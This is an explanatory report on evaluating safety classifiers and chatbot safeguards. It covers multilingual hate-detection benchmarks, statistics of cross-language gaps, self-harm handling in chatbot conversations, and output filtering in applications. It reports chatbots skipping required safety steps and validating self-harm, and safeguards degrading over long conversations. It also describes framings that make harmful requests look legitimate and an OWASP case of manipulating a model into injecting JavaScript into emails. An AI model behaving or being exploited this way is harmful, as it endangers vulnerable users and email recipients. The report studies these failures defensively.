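Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on HateCheck and its multilingual extension, which together cover 11 languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the cases in each language. The evaluation measures whether a system can distinguish implicit hate from harmless text that looks hateful, such as counter-speech. Each language has about 140 cases of implicit hate and at least 418 harmless ones.

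The researchers compared the systems with the native speakers who had labelled these cases when the tests were first built. They scored the speakers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases that a person labelled correctly. Someone who gets 90% of the hateful cases and 80% of the harmless ones right has a balanced accuracy of 0.85. For a yes-or-no decision, balanced accuracy equals AUC, so the two measures are comparable. The word list gives no scores, so the table also shows balanced accuracy for it. On both measures, guessing would score about 0.5.

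| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Native annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Italian | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Polish | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Portuguese | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
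| German | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Dutch | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mandarin | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Of the 55 pairs of system and language, 51 scored reliably below the annotators, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the annotators had set a low standard by calling 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, where the difference was too small to be certain.

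The larger guards did much better than the small one in nine languages, with an average AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.65. They were barely better in Arabic and no better in Latin-script Hindi. Qwen3Guard 8B missed between 9% and 24% of implicit hate in the nine languages, but 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi. Both languages were in PolyGuard's training data, so official support for a language is weak evidence that a guard handles it well.

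PolyGuard flagged harmless text and missed implicit hate more often in Arabic than in most other languages. It flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic cases, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the implicit hate, compared with at most 6% in the nine languages where it did well.

The word list flagged 53% of harmless cases in English. In Arabic, it contained so few of the relevant words that it flagged only 4% of harmless cases and missed all the implicit hate. In Hindi it flagged nothing, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari and the test is in Latin script. Comparing only false positives would therefore make the list look best in Hindi, where it detected no hate.

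The guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots, so this test, like the English one, falls outside their intended task. PolyGuard received each case as a request with an empty reply. However, HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some systems may have trained on it, which would inflate their scores. None of the 11 languages is truly low-resource, and results for languages such as Ewe or Konkani could well be worse.

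The researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour rather than harmful words. They argue that existing systems rely too much on wording, and that acts such as asking a child to keep a secret are easier to recognise across languages than vocabulary is. Tuteliq has an interest in both claims. The results support the first claim, and others can check them because the researchers published their code and the systems' answers. The researchers did not test the second claim, and no public dataset yet contains the examples needed to test it.

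### Why another test found almost no gap

Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, found little difference in accuracy between English and ten South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on safety data in all eleven languages. Its F1 on responses was 89.4 in English and averaged 88.4 in the other ten, a gap of one point. On prompts, the gap was 1.2 points.

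Much of the contrast with Sabadin and colleagues' results comes from how the tests were designed. Bramhecha and colleagues took their training and test examples from the same dataset and translated both with Google Translate, so IndicGuard was tested on the same categories of harm and style of translation it was trained on. Google Translate produces Hindi in Devanagari, while Sabadin and colleagues' Hindi cases are in Latin script. Sabadin and colleagues' test also consists entirely of implicit hate and harmless text that resembles hate, whereas IndicGuard's test includes many explicit violations.

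The two F1 scores for Hindi, 89 for IndicGuard and 64 for HaloGuard on PolyGuardPrompts, differ partly because they are calculated differently. The HaloGuard score measures only how well the guard finds harmful text. Bramhecha and colleagues mainly use weighted F1, which calculates F1 separately for harmful and harmless text and averages the two according to how common each is. HaloGuard's error rates imply that its weighted F1 on PolyGuardPrompts would be about 87 in Hindi and 95 in English. Using weighted F1 would therefore shrink HaloGuard's gap between the two languages from 23 points to about 9.

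IndicGuard did less well on culturally specific cases, including references to religion and caste, where its average response F1 was 82.5, compared with 86.9 for general harm. It also did less well in six languages absent from its training data, where response F1 ranged from 78.1 in Konkani to 84.3 in Nepali. These results are decent for new languages, but the test sentences were again closely related to its training data.

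Bramhecha and colleagues also report that the guard flagged none of the safe prompts in XSTest, an English test for false alarms. This figure seems to result from a labelling mistake. Their published percentages fit a set of 449 unsafe prompts and one safe prompt, whereas XSTest consists largely of safe prompts that sound dangerous. The result is therefore almost no evidence about false alarms in English, let alone in Tamil.

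### Local rules and African languages

Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark without translation. They took 17 laws, draft laws and guidelines on AI from 13 jurisdictions and had a language model extract safety rules from each in its original language. Models then wrote requests and responses in that language, some of which broke a rule and some of which nearly did. The benchmark covers 13 language settings, counting Canadian French separately from French.

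Existing guards did poorly on the responses, with F1 scores of 2 for OpenAI's moderation service, 6 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and 61 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B. Llama Guard 3 1B scored 45, but it flagged about 45% of both the harmful and the harmless responses, which is no better than guessing.

These scores are weak evidence of a language problem. Some of the rules concern the duties of companies that develop or use AI, which fall outside the training of a guard built to detect threats or bomb recipes. The researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each text, and it did much better. Most of the other guards cannot use a rule supplied this way. The labels also came from models, and native speakers who labeled a sample of requests and responses agreed with them 81.6% of the time. The benchmark mainly shows that a guard with fixed categories does not enforce a local rule in any language.

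In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of material in English as well as African languages, which makes it easier to separate the effect of language from the effect of the rules. They started with questions written by doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules, and two other models wrote a conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it. The researchers then used Google Translate to translate the policies and conversations into ten African languages.

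| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

If half of the conversations break the policy, a guard that flags every conversation gets an F1 of 67. The last three guards in the table score below that even in English, presumably because they judge by their own fixed categories, so PolyGuard's steady scores across languages are not a sign of good performance. The models at the top of the table can follow a policy, but their scores drop by 12 to 15 points when only the language of the conversation changes.

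Most of the models that can follow a policy did better when the policy was in English than when it was translated. An operator in Lagos could try writing its safety rules in English even if its chatbot responds in Yoruba. Bad translations may explain part of this advantage, because the translated policies had much lower quality scores than the conversations before filtering (43% against 92% in Igbo).

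Translation quality is the main weakness of the benchmark. One native speaker in each of four languages checked 20 examples, and the team used their judgments to set a minimum quality score for all ten languages. This cutoff removed three quarters of the Igbo test examples and left only 39 in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. Nyanja also had the highest error rate when everything was in the local language, at 44% compared with 24% in Swahili, but with so few examples, its ranking could easily be due to chance.

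### How large a gap chance can produce

People often summarise a multilingual test by subtracting the error rate in the best language from the error rate in the worst. This exaggerates the differences between languages when samples are small. Suppose a guard has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a researcher tests 100 cases per language. Some languages will have 7 errors and others 13 by chance, so the researcher will report a gap of at least six percentage points even though the true gap is zero.

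If the true error rate is p and each language has m cases, the expected gap is roughly

d × √(p(1 − p) / m).

The square root is the typical random error in one language's result, here √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The number d is the average distance between the highest and lowest of several random draws, measured in typical errors. It is about 1.1 for two languages, 3.1 for ten and 3.7 for twenty. The expected gap across ten languages is therefore about 9.2 points, even when the guard performs equally well in all of them. This matches Sabadin and colleagues' simulations. With 400 cases per language instead of 100, the expected gap is still 4.6 points.

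The bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty, does not solve this. It repeatedly draws new samples from the collected results and recalculates the gap to get a range of plausible values. But the gap is the worst score minus the best, which can never be negative, so the range always lies above zero. In the simulations, intervals meant to contain the true gap 95% of the time never contained it when it was zero, and contained it only 64–76% of the time when it was 10 points.

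Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. It shuffles the correct and incorrect answers between languages many times, keeping the number of cases in each language the same, and records how large an accuracy gap appears by chance. In their own data, many cases shared a sentence template, so they shuffled whole templates. Each language had only about 20 templates for implicit hate, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as for independent cases.

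Some of the differences between languages are far too large to be due to chance. Qwen3Guard 8B's miss rate for implicit hate differed by 68.6 points between English and Latin-script Hindi, when chance would produce a gap of about 23.5. Without Hindi, the largest gap was still 54.9 points, against an expected 20.1. The model's false-positive rates varied by 11.2 points between languages, less than the 11.6 expected by chance, so there is no good evidence that it raised more false alarms in one language than in another.

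The same arithmetic applies to the other benchmarks. On PolyGuardPrompts, which has about 284 harmful responses in each of 17 languages, HaloGuard missed 7.5% of them on average. Chance would produce a gap of 5 or 6 points in the miss rate, so the 17.6-point difference between Hindi and English is almost certainly real. On IndicGuard's test, the response F1 scores for all 11 languages are within 1.4 points of each other, a spread that could be entirely chance, so ranking the languages by these scores would be pointless.

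Sabadin and colleagues calculate that an operator testing a guard in its customers' languages needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language with a 20% error rate when the others have a 10% rate. If that language's error rate is 15%, the operator needs about 800 cases per language. It needs this many harmful cases to measure the miss rate, and the same number of harmless cases to measure the false-positive rate.

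## Self-harm in conversations with chatbots and how it is detected

Toxicity classifiers and most guard models check a text for harmful content. But even without a jailbreak, a conversation about self-harm can go wrong because the chatbot leaves something out, such as a question about whether the user is safe, or because a problem develops over dozens of replies that each look acceptable.

### How a chatbot comes to support self-harm

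In post-training, chat models learn to give replies that people like, and people tend to like agreement. A model that agrees too readily can accept a user's hopeless account of their life, or their reasons for telling no one, when a good friend would question both.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a chatbot's safety depends on the user's reactions. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17, and a language model played the teenager. At certain points, the researchers copied the conversation and had the teenager react differently in each copy, for example by accepting or declining a suggestion to talk to a parent. When the teenager declined outside help, failures to handle emotional dependence on the chatbot rose by 17.6 percentage points, and 17 of the 18 chatbots got worse.

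Nine of the chatbots also returned the reasoning they had generated before replying. Sometimes this reasoning mentioned a risk but included a plan to skip or delay a step that the clinicians' criteria required. The stated reason was almost always that the teenager had refused that step. Respecting a refusal is usually right, but here it can leave a person who is at risk with nobody to talk to except the chatbot.

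Anthropic describes a milder kind of agreement in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. The model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a coping strategy, or validated users' fears about seeking help. The same replies discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support, but Anthropic considers the validating statements undesirable in any context. It changed the model's instructions on claude.ai, which partly fixed the problem.

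A fictional or academic purpose can also make a dangerous request look harmless. The stated purpose is usually true, since novelists write about suicide and nurses study it. But a person may use a character to talk about themselves, without meaning to deceive anyone. Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. Their example concerned violent extremism, so the finding is only indirect evidence about self-harm.

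Users often hint that they are at risk without saying so. Mock and colleagues found that chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. The chatbots may have failed because they did not always recognize the risk. When a teenager's opening message contained a warning sign, the chatbots treated it as a safety concern in their reasoning 69% of the time. In another 30% of cases, they mentioned the sign without connecting it to any risk.

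An AI judge marked 66% of replies as failures when the model's reasoning did not identify the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but did not include a plan for every required action, and 14% when the plan covered them all. Some of this difference may be because obvious risks are easier to handle, and the saved reasoning may not include everything that influenced the reply.

### Safeguards in long conversations

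In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions". It explained that ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but eventually give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages over a long time. The statement followed cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, some of which led to lawsuits.

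OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. The model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, but its input gets longer. After several hours, the user's first mention of suicide is a small part of a text that is mostly the user's views and the model's sympathetic replies. Language models tend to continue a text in the same manner, which is a plausible explanation for the degradation, though OpenAI did not explain it in detail.

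Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 5% over 10 replies and 63% over 200. Researchers therefore have to compare the failure rate of early replies with that of late ones to show that safeguards weaken during a conversation.

In the August statement, OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

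In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and a feature that lets adults name a trusted person whom ChatGPT can notify.

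In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI reported that its updates improved safe responses in difficult self-harm cases by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It did not give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave failures in 40% of cases, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave them in 10%.

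OpenAI's models have not improved steadily in how they handle self-harm. The August 2026 system card showed that GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe replies about three times as often as the previous model in simulated long conversations about self-harm. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did significantly better in conversations where no single message reveals what the user intends. OpenAI ran all these tests itself, so they are better evidence of changes between its models than of how often ChatGPT fails.

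### Three detection tasks

A detector can assess whether a user's messages suggest that the person is at risk, whether a single reply is harmful, or how well a chatbot handled a whole conversation. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that a detector will succeed at the others. A user in danger may get excellent replies, and a reply that looks fine by itself may ignore something the user wrote an hour earlier.

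A toxicity score helps little with any of these tasks because both a user's despair and a reply that encourages it can be worded politely.

The self-harm categories of moderation services cover both user messages and model replies. OpenAI's intent category describes the speaker's state, while its categories for instructions and for promotion or depiction describe the content. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 also reports separate scores for the model on intent and instructions. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard each have a single category for suicide and self-harm, so the category alone doesn't show whether a flagged message expresses distress or asks for instructions. Developers would probably want their applications to respond differently to the two.

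### Recognising a user at risk

A flag shows that a message may be about self-harm, but a clinician also wants to know how urgent the danger is. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested whether moderation services can measure this. A psychiatrist rated 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicidal thoughts on four levels, based on an established clinical scale:

- Indicator: the post mentions suicide but shows no sign that the writer is at risk. It might express worry about a friend.
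- Ideation: the writer is hopeless or wishes not to exist, but has no specific plan.
- Behavior: the writer has active suicidal thoughts, with signs of planning or urgency.
- Attempt: the post describes a past or imminent attempt, or immediate danger.

The recommended response ranges from information about support services at the lowest level to emergency care at the highest. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 0.86 at separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones, but a system that flagged every post would have had an F1 of 0.79, because about 65% of the posts belonged to the higher levels.

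The service was poor at telling the four levels apart. Its F1 score averaged 0.395 across the levels, and it put too many posts in the most severe level. A general-purpose language model that received the psychiatrist's definitions scored 0.562 without extra training. Asking for step-by-step reasoning worsened the results on these long posts but improved them on a separate set of short statements written by clinicians.

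The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions and rated the posts, which probably favoured the model that was given those definitions. Two colleagues independently rated 20 of the posts and never differed from the original ratings by more than one level, but the other 496 ratings depend on one person. The study also measures agreement with a clinician's assessment rather than accuracy in predicting what someone will do. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance.

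A chatbot can use everything the user has written so far to detect risk, whereas forum posts stand alone. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a system in which a small classifier reads each new message together with all the previous turns and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. A slower reasoning step then checks whether the risk is real, and if it is, the system starts a set procedure for getting help. The classifier can flag doubtful cases because a false alarm at the first step only uses some extra computation.

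### How many users show signs of risk

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. In February 2026 the company reported more than 900 million weekly users. If 0.15% of users were still having such conversations, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. They are counted because their messages contain these indicators, and no clinician has assessed them.

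Such estimates are very sensitive to errors in the classifier. Suppose that 0.05% of messages really contain signs of risk, and that a classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 1.04% of all messages, or 21 times the true share. A company can correct for this with

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

But if the company believed its false-positive rate was 0.95% when it was actually 1%, its estimate would be 0.11%, twice the true figure. OpenAI similarly compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and warns that its estimates may change materially. The post gives no error rates for its classifier, so the estimates are more useful as rough magnitudes than as exact figures.

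### Judging a single reply

Leading models now do very well on single messages about self-harm. In Anthropic's tests, when Fable 5.1 ran without instructions from an operator, it gave a harmless reply to 99.3% of risky requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On claude.ai, it gave a harmless reply to 100% of risky requests and refused 0.45% of harmless ones.

Anthropic ran these tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and they are some of the few published results on self-harm outside English. However, it reports only the average, 99.3%. One language could have a rate of 95.1% if the requests were spread evenly and the other six had perfect scores. There is little data to check this more closely. Krishnan and colleagues mention a Korean collection of 452 posts, but its labels show how harmful the content is to readers, not how much danger the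 writer is in.

OpenAI deliberately tests its models on harder conversations. In October 2025, its automated graders rated 91% of an updated GPT-5's replies compliant on more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm, up from 77% before the update. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

A guard model that checks replies only for encouragement of self-harm or instructions for it would miss most of the failures that Mock and colleagues recorded for indirect risk. For example, a chatbot might help a distressed teenager with their homework and never ask about what they wrote earlier, yet its replies would contain no harmful content. To catch this failure, the guard model needs the earlier messages and a list of what a good reply should include.

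### Judging a whole conversation

Fable 5.1's results change greatly when Anthropic tests entire conversations. A second model plays a user who follows a plan written by policy experts, and the tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Fable 5.1 passed 60% of the self-harm conversations without an operator's instructions and 94% with the instructions used on claude.ai. The margins of error (14 and 7 points) suggest that Anthropic used only about 50 conversations, so the difference between the 60% score and Mythos 5's 54% could easily be chance. The effect of the instructions is too large to be chance, so operators who don't write similar ones may get a much less safe chatbot.

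Mock and colleagues ran each scenario both without instructions and with instructions that stated the user's age, told the chatbot to prioritise safety and discouraged emotional dependence. This produced 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. An AI judge assessed them against 22 criteria that the researchers had developed with clinicians. The table shows the share of cases in which the chatbots failed.

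| Criterion | No instructions | Teen safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The instructions worked well against behaviour they explicitly prohibited, but they did not make the chatbots better at responding to hints. Results also varied greatly between chatbots. Without instructions, the overall failure rate was 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

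Each scenario had several versions, and the researchers counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any of them, so these rates do not mean that chatbots fail in almost half of conversations. In individual versions, the failure rates without instructions were 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports results that appear much more favourable. The researchers tested 33 models in 125 configurations, each in 200 simulated conversations that involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk. The average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100, and scores for supportive conversation were also very high. The average was lower, at 79.9, for exploring risk (seeking the information needed to understand the danger), and individual scores ranged from 22 to 93.

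The two studies agree more than their headline numbers suggest. Both found that chatbots were good at sounding supportive and weaker at finding out what was wrong. The numbers are not directly comparable because *K-Bench* averages many items that nearly every model passes, while *SAFE-Teen* counts the worst version of each scenario and uses teenagers who often disclose little.

*K-Bench* also casts some doubt on OpenAI's decision to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Higher reasoning settings brought no improvement on average, and instructions to behave like a therapist mainly helped the weaker models. However, moving a conversation to another model may not have the same effect as changing a setting.

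Neither study shows how chatbots behave with real people at risk. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with real users and found them similar, but the real conversations contained no risk because the original studies had excluded people who showed any. Clinicians, but no teenagers, rated the realism of some of Mock and colleagues' simulated teenagers. Conversations in both studies ended after at most 20 turns or exchanges, so the studies couldn't detect the problem OpenAI described, which appears after many messages over a long period.

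### How far the judges agree

These tests need a standard for a good reply, and clinicians often disagree about it. Jafari and colleagues gave three psychiatrists the same instructions and had them rate 360 replies from four models on eight factors related to safety and quality. Their agreement was poor on every factor and lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm. On one factor, they agreed less than chance would predict.

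*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of a test called VERA-MH, found much better agreement. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety.

| Study | What clinicians judged | Agreement between clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 replies | 0.09–0.30, where 1 is perfect |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | 90 conversations | 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance |
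| OpenAI | more than 1,800 replies | 71–77% identical verdicts |
| Vowels and colleagues, most items | 151 conversations | 89.4% identical ratings |
| Vowels and colleagues, severity of suicide risk | 151 conversations | 65.7% identical ratings |

The percentages overstate agreement because they include agreement by chance. Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of replies. If each approves half of all replies, they would agree on 50% by chance, and agreement corrected for chance is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48. If each approves 80% of replies, they would agree on 68% by chance, and the corrected figure is 0.19.

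The type of question probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Clinicians usually agree on whether a chatbot asked about immediate danger. They agree much less when they rate the overall quality of a reply on a five-point scale, because the rating depends on what they think a chatbot is for. Detailed checklists therefore give more consistent results, but whoever writes the checklist has already decided some of the points on which clinicians would disagree.

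Language models do most of the judging in large tests, after researchers check them against clinicians. GPT-4o, the judge in *K-Bench*, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while agreement between individual clinicians was 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge was more consistent than the clinicians were with one another. But the judge could get the higher figure without being more accurate than a clinician, because a consensus removes many individual mistakes. If three clinicians and a judge each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent mistakes, any two clinicians agree 82% of the time, but the judge agrees with the clinicians' majority 88% of the time.

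An overall agreement figure can also hide weak results on the hardest questions. GPT-4o matched the consensus on the severity of suicide risk only 77.5% of the time. In *SAFE-Teen*, the AI judge matched the clinicians' majority view in 91% of comparisons, but most of these concerned whether a criterion applied. On the 58 comparisons where the clinicians rated an actual response, chance-corrected agreement was 0.66. Some recorded failures are therefore likely to be the judge's mistakes.

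### Misses and false alarms

A missed warning sign can contribute to a death. A false alarm usually does less damage, but it can cut off someone who was asking for help, or block a survivor's account of recovery or a teacher's prevention leaflet. If a chatbot stops responding whenever people mention suicide, they may also learn not to mention it.

If p is the probability that a user is at risk, M the harm of failing to act when they are, and F the harm of acting when they are not, acting is better on average when

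p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If failing to act is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the application should act whenever the risk is above 1%. But the harm of a false alarm depends heavily on the action. A gentle question does little harm to a user who is safe, so a chatbot can ask one on slight evidence. Ending the conversation or alerting a relative needs much stronger evidence. A single threshold for every action is therefore hard to justify, which is one practical reason to measure severity instead of relying on a yes-or-no flag.

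Krishnan and colleagues warn that a system which treats every disclosure as an emergency exhausts crisis services and subjects people at low risk to needless escalation, while one that always responds mildly may fail someone in immediate danger. The moderation service they tested tended towards the first error because it overestimated severity. A year earlier, OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's own classifiers underestimated it, so an operator can't assume that a detector errs in the same direction for every kind of text.

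*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested how well filters block high-risk medical questions, many of them disguised as legitimate, without blocking harmless clinical ones. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma both blocked more than 98% of the high-risk questions, but Llama Guard 3 also blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost no harmless questions but only 46% of the high-risk ones. The paper did not test self-harm questions separately, so the exact rates may not apply to them.

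### Refusing, referring and continuing to talk

Everyone in this debate agrees that a chatbot should not give methods of self-harm. They disagree about what it should do after declining.

A chatbot that refuses to discuss self-harm avoids acting as an unqualified therapist, and cannot be drawn into a long conversation in which its safeguards weaken. But Jafari and colleagues note that a generic disclaimer can feel invalidating and may fail to connect a person in crisis with help. Someone who has told nobody else may take it to mean that the subject is unacceptable.

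Referral connects the user with people who can do what a chatbot can't. ChatGPT directs users in the US to 988, a suicide and crisis line that takes calls and texts, users in the UK to Samaritans, and users elsewhere to Find A Helpline, an international directory. A referral is less useful if the user has already declined it or had a bad experience with such a service. Mock and colleagues' criteria also allow for the possibility that an adult at home is unavailable or unsafe, so "talk to your parents" is sometimes bad advice. Chatbots should also be honest about what will happen next. Anthropic considers it an improvement that Mythos 5.1 did not promise that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with the emergency services.

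A chatbot that keeps talking with a user can ask about the danger, find out who could help and encourage the user to contact them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and to distinguish them from urges to self-injure without suicidal intent. But the conversation risks replacing human help, because a warm, patient chatbot available at any hour can make it easier to put off telling anyone else.

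The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed along similar lines. One put safety first, one emphasised keeping the person engaged and one gave more weight to cultural context. Each had a coherent approach, but the same reply could seem responsible to one and cold to another. A model trained on the average of their ratings would learn a compromise that perhaps none of them would recommend.

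A chatbot can combine these options by declining the dangerous part of a request, asking whether the person is in immediate danger, giving a helpline number and continuing to talk while the user decides whether to call. It can press harder for outside help when the risk appears higher. It is still unknown whether this leaves people safer, because these studies rated replies or simulated conversations and did not track what happened to real users.

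## How an application checks and handles model output

An application operator usually can't retrain the model it rents, but it decides where to check the model's text, how sure it must be that a reply is harmful before withholding it, and what to show the user instead.

### From the customer's message to the finished conversation

In the shoe shop example, a customer complains about a late parcel, the model writes an apology, and the shop's software shows it in the chat window and emails a copy.

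The software can check the customer's message before the model writes anything. This is the best moment to notice that a customer is at risk, but the check cannot catch a harmful reply to a harmless message. Some products still check only the input by default. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes one such product, an add-on for a gateway that passes traffic between applications and models.

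A message filter can turn away people who need help. The filter on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grades self-harm text as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft grades accounts of seeking professional help as low and expressed wishes about suicide as medium, so the two strictest settings can both block a user who expresses a wish to die. The service then returns an error advising the developer to modify the prompt and try again. If the application passes this on, a person in crisis will be told to rephrase their message. The application should instead recognise the error and show a message about getting help.

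The application can next check the reply as it streams. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes. By default, the service collects a chunk of text, checks it and then releases it. In asynchronous mode, it releases every token at once and checks in the background, and it guarantees a warning only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 170 English words, longer than many support replies, so the customer may have read the whole reply before the warning arrives. Microsoft suggests removing the text from the screen afterwards. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes the same choice, and the slower, safer mode is also the default there.

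Larger chunks need fewer checks and contain more context, but the customer waits longer for each chunk. The default interval in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* is 50 characters, so a 600-character reply needs 12 checks. A streaming guard avoids most of the wait. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it moderates 64 replies at once on a single high-end chip, which adds about a tenth of a second to a 300-token reply. A streaming guard can still stop a reply that would have turned out fine, or stop a bad one too late.

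Checking the finished reply gives the classifier all the text, but the user has to wait. At 60 tokens a second, a 150-token answer about a parcel appears after 2.5 seconds, which hardly matters. A 1,500-token essay would take 25 seconds, and many users would give up. A support chatbot with short answers therefore has little reason to stream them.

Checking the whole conversation can catch problems that no single reply reveals, such as the missed hints in *SAFE-Teen*. The result comes too late for replies the customer has already read, but it can be used to change the next one. The check also processes the same text repeatedly. If each of 20 turns has 100 tokens, rechecking the whole conversation after every turn means processing 21,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 if each turn is checked once. Running the check every few turns, and immediately after any warning sign, is a reasonable compromise.

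### When text leaves the chat

An operator should check a reply again before sending it outside the application's chat window, because the software can't delete an email from someone's inbox as it can a message in its own chat. The audience may also change, so an earlier check doesn't establish that the reply is suitable for its new readers. A kind reply to someone who has mentioned self-harm can appear on a locked phone, where a relative could read the first line. A public post, like those of Comment Robert, reaches people who never chose to talk to a chatbot.

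A model's output can also harm a computer. In *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, describes a company that has a model write its marketing emails. An attacker manipulates the model into including JavaScript, which then runs in the email programs of recipients whose software is vulnerable. OWASP advises developers to treat a model's output like input from any untrusted user, and to encode it for its destination. For a web page, this means converting characters such as "<" so that the browser displays them as text instead of running them as code. The operator needs both encoding and a toxicity classifier, because the classifier would probably miss JavaScript that contains no abuse, and encoding doesn't remove a threat written in plain English.

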